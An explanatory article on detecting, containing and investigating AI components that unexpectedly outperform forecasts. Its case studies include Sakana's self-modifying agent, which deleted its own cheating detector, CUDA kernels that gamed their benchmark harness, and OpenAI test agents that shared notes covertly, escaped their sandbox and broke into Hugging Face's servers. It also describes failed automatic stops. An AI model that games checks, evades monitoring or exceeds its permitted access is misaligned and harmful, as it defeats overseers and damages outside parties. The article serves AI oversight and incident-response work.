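# When part of an AI system unexpectedly outperforms the whole: shutting it down, isolating it, studying it and deciding whether to restart it

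## What it means for a part to outperform the whole, and what a response consists of

Many AI systems now consist of several components that start, run or train one another. A company may give a language model a research task, and the model may start copies of itself to do parts of it. The company may also let the model write some of the code used to build the next model. Developers usually want these components to do well, but occasionally one does far better than anyone predicted. The developers then have to find out whether the result is genuine, decide whether the component should keep running, and later decide whether it may run again. Computer security teams call organised work of this kind *incident response* and have long practised it. AI developers have much less experience with it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, predicts that AI incident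 response will follow security practice in many respects, but describes the technical skill of containing an AI failure as nascent.

### Parents and subsystems

A *parent system* is the AI system that starts, trains, modifies or supervises another component, or the main system that runs alongside it. A *subsystem* is a component that a parent starts, trains or modifies, or one that runs in parallel with it. The terms are relative, so the same model can be a parent at one time and a subsystem at another. "Outperform" must also refer to a specific task. For example, a calculator is always better at arithmetic than the language model that uses it, and this is no cause for alarm.

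Most of the components that matter here are *agents*, AI models that act through tools, such as a command line or browser, over many steps. In the simplest arrangement, one agent starts another as a helper. For example, a coding agent repairing a program might start a second agent to write the tests. Helper and parent often share the same *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. If they do, a large gap between their scores must come from other differences, such as their instructions, tools, time limits or available information.

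A group of agents running in parallel is harder to predict than a single agent. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, that worked on a problem in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). They reached a near-perfect score in five days, well ahead of human researchers. A group can get further than its members by making more attempts or sharing findings, so a forecast based on one agent's score may be badly off. Stopping one agent also leaves the others running.

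Another case is the successor, a model that an AI system has trained or modified. If a model picks the training data for a smaller model and adjusts its weights, the smaller model may be better or worse than the first at any given task, and it remains as a file after every running process has ended. No laboratory claims to have an AI system that improves itself without humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "we are not there yet", but reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By Anthropic's own count, which Scientific American also reported, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merges.

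A successor can have successors of its own, which complicates any repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing a component and repairing its descendants. A developer who claims a full recovery has to identify the affected descendants, test whether the fault still influences them, and disclose what the developer still cannot reach.

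### How large a surprise

A result calls for a response when it is far from the forecast. Beating the parent is not enough, because developers often build successors to do that. Developers can base a forecast on the component's own past results. During training, they save *checkpoints*, copies of a model at particular points that they can return to, and run an *evaluation* on each, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. If scores rise steadily over three checkpoints, the trend suggests what the fourth will score. Developers can also plot scores against model size and extend the line, or use the parent's score as a rough guide.

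OpenAI has published a real trend of this sort. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for log-perplexity, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 0.99 and 0.91 on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, and that recent models have gone below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to resolve open mathematics problems that the company had been posing to its models. Pachocki expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), does not know which ones. The trend can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text on average, but not what the model will be able to do. Pachocki also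 concedes that a model that reasons at length before it answers becomes more capable without any fall in perplexity.

With a forecast in hand, developers can express surprise as a single number:

surprise = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ usual spread

The spread is the typical size of past forecasting errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system trains a smaller model to repair software. Checkpoints at equal intervals scored 41, 44 and 47 per cent on a repair test, so the developers predict 50 for the next one. The errors in their earlier forecasts of this kind had a standard deviation of 4 points. The parent scores 60. The new checkpoint scores 74, so the surprise is (74 − 50) ÷ 4 = 6, or six times the usual error. A score of 58 would have been below the parent's but still given a surprise of 2. If the developers had predicted 63 and observed 64, the checkpoint would have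 beaten the parent with a surprise of only 0.25.

The divisor in the formula must measure how well the developers forecast. If the same checkpoint varies by 2 points between repeated runs of the test, dividing by 2 might give a surprise of 12, but that 2 measures only how noisy the test is. A laboratory that runs 200 evaluations on each checkpoint should also expect four or five results above 2 by luck alone, if its errors follow a bell curve. A *stop rule*, a condition fixed in advance that requires work to halt when a result meets it, would therefore halt work constantly if its threshold were 2. A threshold of 6 would almost never be reached by chance, though a laboratory with a couple of dozen past forecasts knows very little about how often it makes large errors.

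A stop rule can apply even when a model's capabilities surprise no one. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) summarises Pachocki's own proposal, under which developers would agree on a capability limit and hold there until their means of monitoring AI behaviour reach a concrete milestone. They would have to hold even if a model reached the limit exactly on schedule.

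### Four explanations for a surprising score

A surprise of 6 is a reason to look, and the developers may find any of four things.

The most mundane explanation is faulty measurement. A grader may have accepted wrong answers, or someone may have compared two runs with different time limits. The developers repeat the test with fresh problems and a second grader, and if the unexpected result disappears, they can put the component back into use. They should then recheck every other score from the same test. Even an accurate score may not predict performance outside the test. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the nine Claude copies' winning method to its production model. Anthropic acknowledged that the task had been unusually well suited to automation.

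*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and the nine copies also attempted this repeatedly. A score earned this way overstates ability, but the behaviour is itself a finding. Reward hacking does most damage during *reinforcement learning* (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score, because the trick then becomes part of the weights. Correcting the scorer afterwards does not remove it, and the developers may have to return to a checkpoint from before the trick appeared. Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit to cheating when questioned afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Investigators rely more on the *transcript*, the record of one agent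 run with its reasoning, actions and tool results. But the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, may not reflect everything that drives its behaviour.

A component may also have had access or information it should not have had. Developers test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, but sandboxes sometimes fail. The Swiss site cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* recounts how an OpenAI model got answers from an outside chatbot during a run in which it should have had no internet access. In another case, Axios reports, staff at the security firm Xbow forgot to switch on the guardrails for a lab test, and the firm's agent broke into a system. In such cases the score hardly matters. The developers have to close the connection, trace everything the component touched and notify the owners.

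If the result passes all these checks, the explanation is real capability. This case demands the most work from the developers, because they chose their safeguards for a weaker component. They have to restrict access to the weights, repeat the safety evaluations at the new level and then decide on *redeployment*, the return of a stopped model or component to use, with or without new limits. Nothing is broken, so the response doesn't end with a repair. Some results make real capability easier to establish. For example, a correct solution to an open mathematics problem is hard to attribute to a stolen answer key, because no key exists.

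More than one explanation can be true at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's parallel test agents left a closed test and attacked the website of another company, Hugging Face, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026). The agents used access they were forbidden to have, and they also showed real skill at breaking in, whether or not their test scores were valid. An investigator who stops at the first explanation that fits will miss the other. Under any of the four explanations, the first step is to pause the component while someone checks.

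### The stages of a response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the stages of a response. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. The 2012 edition described a cycle from preparation to lessons learned, at a time when most organisations finished with an incident in a day or two. The new edition uses six "Functions": three for preparation (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three for the response itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). NIST wrote them for attacks on computer networks, but they apply fairly easily to AI components.

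| Function | In the NIST guide | Applied to a subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and assign authority | Name who may halt a training run |
| Identify | Understand current risks and collect lessons | List which components can start or train others |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Keep each component in a sandbox with few permissions |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Compare scores and transcripts with the forecast |
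| Respond | Triage, analyse, contain, eradicate | Confirm the result, halt the component, find and remove the cause |
| Recover | Restore systems and verify them | Return to a sound checkpoint, retest, decide on redeployment |

Nelson and colleagues' definition of an incident fits unexpected performance poorly. They define an event as any observable occurrence, while an incident must jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", or violate or threaten to violate law or policy. A subsystem score of 74 where the developers expected 50 meets neither condition. It is only an event, and under the guide's definition no further action is required. A laboratory that wants its staff to act on such a result has to write that into its own policy, which is the practical case for a stop rule.

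*Containment*, for an AI component, means stopping it from having further effect by halting it, cutting its connections or locking away its weights. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows a contained system to survive without being deleted, as long as it can no longer operate freely before recovery begins. Eradication removes the cause. In *AIR* (2026), a design that checks an agent after every completed step, containment halts the harm, recovery restores the environment to a safe configuration, and eradication comes last, as a new rule that screens the agent's later plans for the same mistake. NIST's guide tells responders to inspect backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. Checkpoints need the same inspection, since a behavior that developers notice in June may already be present in the copy from May.

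Detecting a problem does not by itself stop the system. When the OpenAI model reached the outside chatbot on 20 September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually.

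### Stopping fast and keeping the evidence

*So You Think You've Been Compromised*, a fact sheet from NCCIC, a US government cyber centre, lists turning off the computer first among its "don'ts" for security responders, because shutdown wipes whatever the machine held only in working memory. The sheet also warns against disconnecting the machine at once, which can tip off an attacker, but it concedes that a machine left online may keep leaking data and asks responders to weigh the two risks. Nelson and colleagues lean towards acting quickly. They note that some organisations let an intruder continue inside a decoy environment to gather evidence, but call this intentional delay potentially dangerous.

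A middle course is to stop the component from acting on anything outside while leaving its surroundings intact. Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a course page, teaches students to isolate the machine and copy the short-lived data before cleaning up. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists the equivalent steps for an agent: revoke its credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues and take a snapshot of its sandbox, then preserve the logs, the conversation history and the agent's stored memory.

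Unlike the investigator of a hacked server, AI developers own the system they are investigating and can run it again. Their *forensic analysis*, which uses preserved evidence to work out what happened, how and why, can therefore include *resampling*. This means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence altered, to see whether its behaviour changes. Resampling requires the weights, the transcript and enough of the sandbox to recreate the original conditions, so deleting them too soon makes the experiment impossible as well as destroying the record.

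### The nearest cases

Three searches on 4 December 2026, one of the web and two of news, found no laboratory that had publicly reported shutting down a component solely because it outperformed its parent. The closest cases all involved behaviour or security. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* concerns a long-running model whose steps looked fine individually but not as a sequence. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, attributed an August slowdown at OpenAI to security and alignment concerns. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pauses advanced model development after AI agents bypass safeguards again* quotes a statement in which OpenAI attributed its September pause to a gap in network controls. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gives safety as the reason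 for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic has come closest to treating capability alone as a reason to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day delay before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. However, the delay is a precaution and not a response to an incident. An exact case may also exist but be unpublished. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached one of the agency's websites, and the company has far less reason to disclose a surprising test score that harmed nobody outside it.

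The cases worth studying are therefore those that match in part and are well documented. Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is the example of a successor, and OpenAI's agents of July 2026 are the example of a parallel group. Other episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic are included because they show an investigation or a restart decision in detail. Other dangerous fields provide precedents that AI lacks. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP, in the Khaleej Times report, that developers need to treat test environments like biocontainment labs. Pathogen research has a near-exact match in a grant that required work to stop if a modified virus outgrew its parent strain. Nuclear engineering has examples of reactions that exceeded predictions. Electronic trading has the example of a firm with no working procedure for stopping its own software, although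 the problem there was unrelated to how capable the software was.

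## Sakana AI's self-modifying agent and code optimiser: one reported gain that held and one that did not

In 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, helped to publish two systems in which AI models rewrote code and the results scored far above the starting point. The gain reported for the first, the Darwin Gödel Machine, held up in most of its developers' tests. Within days of the release of the second, the AI CUDA Engineer, outsiders ran its code and found that the largest reported gains did not hold up. Neither is an exact case of a subsystem surprising its developers by outperforming its parent, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers wanted later generations to beat earlier ones, and the AI CUDA Engineer produced small programs that are not AI systems. But in both cases somebody had to work out whether a large gain was real capability, a faulty measurement or a trick, and the published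 details show how they did it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each rewrite instead. They started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The rewrites changed only the Python code around the underlying model, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it worked. The model's weights stayed fixed (the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

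Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A fixed program, which the agents cannot edit, draws parents at random, giving each agent this weight:

weight = [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 ÷ (1 + working children)]

The score is the fraction of test tasks that the agent solved, and a working child is one that can still edit code. An agent with a score of 0.5 and four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent with a score of 0.4 and no working children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the lower-scoring agent is nearly three times as likely to become a parent. This keeps the search from getting stuck on the highest-scoring agent. On SWE-bench, one of the two coding tests, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents.

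Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, and the edited version is the child. One child could replace a particular passage in a file, whereas its parent had to overwrite the whole file. Many later agents built on that change.

The child then attempts 10 test tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half of the children on SWE-bench met this condition. An 80-cycle run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

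### How much of the gain held

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems reported in open-source projects. The self-modifying agent's score on it rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On a sample of 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the whole of Polyglot, the rise was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

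The larger test removed about a third of the apparent gain, as one would expect. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points at this level, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. A developer who sees a surprising score from the best of 80 attempts should expect some shrinkage on a retest even if nothing is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method removed:

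| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the gain almost disappears. Self-modification matters less than the system's name implies. When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so only the other 11 of the 30 depended on improved agents making the changes. The comparison also somewhat favours the full method, because each run cost about twice as much as a run of either of the first two reduced versions. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 38 was not a fluke.

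The better evidence comes from testing the agents in conditions they had not evolved in. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent 59.5. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with the starting agent's 14.2. The gain on SWE-bench from evolving on Polyglot was much smaller, from 20.0 to 24.5. When the agent that evolved on Polyglot with the model o3-mini was run with either Claude model instead, it gained only about a point on Polyglot, from 32.0 to 33.3 and from 35.6 to 36.8. This last result looks more like evidence that the Polyglot improvements mostly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini than evidence that they generalise across models, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it.

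The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is particularly important because o1 could have leaked SWE-bench answers to the coding agent through its suggestions. When o1 diagnosed a failure on SWE-bench, its instructions included the official tests for that task, which the agent never saw during evaluation. The authors read the logs and code changes and found no sign of a leak, and leaked SWE-bench tests could not have helped on Polyglot. So the SWE-bench gain is probably real, though less general than the paper claims. The authors did all of these checks themselves, but they released their code so that others can repeat the runs.

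### A child that removed its own detector

In Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, every agent ran in a sandbox with restricted network access and a strict time limit. Each agent could change only its own Python code, and nobody used the evolved agents for real software work. The paper describes the experiments as running "under human supervision", but the system tested changes without prior human approval. People watched the scores and could inspect the archive, which records every edit made to turn a parent agent into its child.

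The record proved useful in a side experiment. The Claude model sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported six passing tests that had never run. The model then read such logs as input, so it went on as though its code worked. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this, giving it a new score to maximise, with a maximum of 2. Their code inserted special markers whenever the agent used a tool. The agent lost points if a marker appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call.

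In 150 cycles, one agent, number 96, reached 1.67 without gaming the check. Number 114 scored a perfect 2.0, but only because it had deleted the code that recorded the markers, against explicit instructions. The checker therefore found nothing, even though the imitation continued.

The archive let the researchers find the exact step where this began. Agent 114 was two modifications away from the starting agent, and the deletion was in the second. A comment in the new code described the deletion as a change to a structured format, which a reviewer could easily mistake for tidying up. The archive also lists any later agents built from agent 114, which would have inherited the deletion. Developers could remove that branch and continue from agent 114's parent.

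The step was easy to find because the edits were short and in readable code. If the system had retrained its model's weights, parent and child would have differed in a vast set of numbers, and the developers would have had to test saved checkpoints one by one to find where the behaviour started.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents, because agents that could read them gamed them more often. Hiding them did not prevent the gaming either, because the scoring depended on markers in code that the agents could edit. It is safer to record tool use somewhere outside the agent, where the agent has no permission to write.

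### The AI CUDA Engineer

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Fast kernels make models cheaper to run, but few people can write them. The AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana announced in February 2025, translates an operation from PyTorch, a common AI programming library, into a kernel. Several language models then propose faster versions over ten rounds of four attempts. A program called the test harness compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed.

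The announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported on its project page a speed-up of 381 times for one operation, instance normalisation, and 147 times for a type of matrix multiplication. The same page gives the median speed-up over all 250 tasks as 1.34 times. A result of 381 times was so far above the median that it needed checking before anyone announced it.

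Outside users checked the reported speedup. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user found the code ran three times slower than the original, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the discrepancy to a subtle error in Sakana's code. Another user, main_horse, tested the kernels and found that the system had discovered a flaw in how the harness used memory, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the task set Sakana had used, lists a similar trick, in which a kernel runs very fast because it does nothing, and the harness reads an output from reused memory.

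Sakana conceded the point in a public statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* preserves. The company thanked main_horse, apologised, said it had strengthened the harness and promised to revise the paper. By 24 February, four days after the paper's date, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) included an update on the admission. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha said the real gain was closer to 10 to 100 per cent, or 1.1 to 2 times the original speed.

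In the revised version of Lange and colleagues' paper, the best kernels charted for the two record operations run about 4 times as fast as PyTorch, down from 381 and 147 times on the project page. The median speed-up is still 1.34, because a few absurd values affect a median much less than an average. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the method on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

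The same paper introduced robust-kbench, a stricter set of tests. KernelBench had tested each task with one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could pass by working only for that configuration. Robust-kbench varies the inputs and starting values, times each kernel in several ways, and also tests the backward computations that training requires. Under these conditions, the best forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, a useful gain but far less than a hundredfold one. Sakana AI now shows this later paper's abstract at the address of the original announcement, so old links no longer lead to the original claim or its retraction.

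### Four checks for a surprising gain

The two cases suggest four checks that a surprising result should pass before anyone relies on it. The checks catch different faults, and none is enough on its own.

In an *independent rerun*, someone outside the team runs the component on their own machine and compares it with their own baseline. This alone was enough to refute the AI CUDA Engineer's main claim. A rerun is weaker evidence if it uses the original harness, because any flaw in the harness will affect the new result too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's three Polyglot runs show that the team could reproduce its own result, which is weaker evidence than an outsider reproducing it.

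*Hidden tests* use problems that neither the component nor anything that helped to build it has seen. It is easy to forget to check what the helpers have seen, as o1's access to the official SWE-bench tests shows. For a kernel, hidden tests could include new input sizes and random values. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, an account of testing AI-written speed improvements, points out that tests check outcomes and cannot establish intent. A change can therefore pass every test and still be a trick, so someone should also read the code.

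A *second harness* uses different code to check and time the component, so a trick that works on one harness is unlikely to work on both. This is still necessary. In January 2026 an agent belonging to the start-up Wafer produced a kernel with a claimed speed-up of 104 times. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed the company's checks until engineers added one for determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a harness that tests correctness, numerical stability and determinism before it measures speed. Screening candidates with language models saves machine time, but it can't settle whether an extraordinary result is genuine. The models that Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned to detect faulty kernels were right only 73 to 82 per cent of the time.

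The remaining check is a *physical or theoretical upper limit*, and for kernels the calculation takes minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation has to read 1 gigabyte of data and write 1 gigabyte, and that the GPU can move 2,000 gigabytes per second. No kernel can finish in less than 2 ÷ 2,000 seconds, or 1 millisecond. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds, the largest possible speed-up is

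3 ms ÷ 1 ms = 3 times

Now suppose the harness reports 0.03 milliseconds, a 100-fold speed-up. The kernel would have had to move 2 gigabytes in that time, or about 67,000 gigabytes per second, which is 33 times what the hardware can do. We can therefore tell, without running the kernel again, that either it skipped some of the data or the timer was wrong.

The limit has to be based on the least work the task requires, because the existing program may be wasteful. The revised AI CUDA Engineer paper reports a speed-up of 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Ordinary multiplication of two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and here almost all of them are by zero. Only n² are needed, so a large speed-up is quite believable.

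Another result in the same paper, a 128-fold speedup, shows a different problem. The task applies a convolution (a common, computationally heavy operation), normalises the result and takes an average. Normalisation makes that average zero, at least until training adds an offset. A kernel could therefore skip the convolution and always return the correct answer, zero, but it would be useless in a trained model. The fault is in the task, so a rerun or a second harness with the same task would not reveal it.

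Theoretical upper limits are less helpful for checking agents' reported gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 per cent on SWE-bench was below the best commercial systems of the time, so no such limit could have exposed the score if it had been false. Checking agents depends mostly on hidden tests and on reading what changed.

### Checking while the component runs

All of these checks take time, and meanwhile a real gain continues to have effects. How much this matters depends on what the component does while it waits. A kernel is a file, so until someone runs it, the only drawback of checking is delay, and reviewers can do some of the checking without running it. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers screened kernels from Sakana's archive by reading the code. If the fastest kernel for a task looked like a trick, they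 rejected it and moved to the next.

A self-modifying system can keep changing while it is being investigated. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about six new agents a day on SWE-bench, so it would have produced about 17 more during a three-day investigation if its loop had kept running. Some might have descended from the suspect agent, because the selection rule favours high scorers. If an agent with a true score of 0.40 gamed the benchmark and got 0.74, its selection weight would rise from 0.27 to 0.92, before the adjustment for its number of children. The false score would make it more than three times as likely to have descendants, each of which would also need checking.

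Pausing the whole loop would have caused little disruption, because nobody depended on its output, and it would have stopped the model fees of roughly $1,600 a day. A less disruptive option is to bar the suspect agent and its descendants from becoming parents while the others continue. This is enough if the suspect only gamed its score, but if it has found a way out of its sandbox, other agents may be able to do the same, and the whole loop should stop.

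The calculation is harder for a component that people rely on. Let p be the probability that the gain is real and dangerous, H the expected harm per hour of running in that case, and V the value of an hour's work. A pause during the checks is worthwhile if

p × H > V

With invented figures of 1 per cent for p and $100,000 for H, the left side is $1,000 an hour, so a component doing $200 of work an hour should stop and one doing $5,000 should not. But the checks are supposed to establish p, and H is hardest to estimate for a capability that nobody predicted. A developer who waits for good estimates lets the component run in the meantime. It makes more sense to stop the component first, then do the upper-limit calculation and read the changes, since neither requires it to run, and then carry out the hidden tests in a sandbox chosen for the higher capability.

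More recent systems make this order harder to follow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested every child before letting it become a parent, but an agent that changes in the middle of a task has no such pause during which developers could hold it. They would have to create one, for example by saving the agent's code at every change and blocking each new tool until a separate program has tested it.

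The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its agents from changing its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that newer systems, including Hyperagents, make the modification procedure itself editable. That might speed up improvement, but developers can no longer assume that the rules of the loop stay the same. Agent 114 removed a marker that it could edit, and an agent with wider permissions might remove the record of its own ancestry, so any system of this kind needs a history that it can't alter.

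The checks on a result may also fail to be independent. In 2026 Sakana AI presented *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, which explores whether a model can learn from a team of its own copies, on the view that the model may be the best available judge of its own work. The company acknowledges that a model in such a loop may reinforce its own blind spots. If so, a hundred copies agreeing on a surprising result may be little better evidence than one copy's judgement, and the second harness has to come from outside the loop.

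## OpenAI's parallel test agents in July 2026: early signs, a late stop and the shutdown

Sakana AI's developers had time to examine a suspicious result because a kernel does nothing until someone runs it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents stayed in their sandbox. OpenAI had less time in July 2026. While it was testing two models on hacking problems, agents that were supposed to work alone began to share their findings. They left the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of this behaviour in May and June but did not stop the test until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

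Most of the public record of OpenAI's response comes from two documents it published on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report with a table that gives the time of each main event to the minute. The other is a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### How closely the case fits

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and it relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents were also meant to be isolated from one another, but they communicated by leaving notes on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

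The case also fits in a second way, because one of the two models did far more than the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, took part in the break-in, but most of the activity came from agents running on an internal research prototype called Internal Model 1 (IM1). The two models are comparable in scale, so a forecast based on size would have predicted similar results. OpenAI had trained IM1 for persistence and for collaboration between agents, the abilities that mattered here. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, the company described IM1 as a prerelease model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, OpenAI was describing it instead as a prototype it had never intended to release.

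The evidence for both claims is good but not conclusive. OpenAI's report does not give the number of agents running on each model or include a comparison run in which the same agents worked without a message board. The conclusion about pooling rests on the record of agents picking up one another's discoveries. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores, because most of the agents had already obtained answers by cheating and OpenAI's scorer accepted those answers. A stop rule based only on scores could therefore have missed the most serious part of the episode.

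Scores could still have told the staff where to look. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

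### Early signs, from May to 7 July

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file it could not find. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access. The technical report does not identify the team or explain what it did with this information.

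On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, so the staff may have taken the alert for normal test activity. Agents had already gained administrator control of the server the day before.

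The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the server made the server fail. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that nobody at OpenAI had made. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was good practice because it cut off the agents and kept the evidence. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the shared login and with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

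The responders rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, but they did not fix the model. IM1's agents had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet connection existed, and later reviews found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached an outside website again. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server.

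### The breach and the alert of 19 July

The agents used the package server as an unplanned route to the internet, then got into Hugging Face's systems by combining login details they found online with flaws in its software. They first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

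Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. Responders connected the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They did not yet know that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they examined files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

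### Containment, step by step

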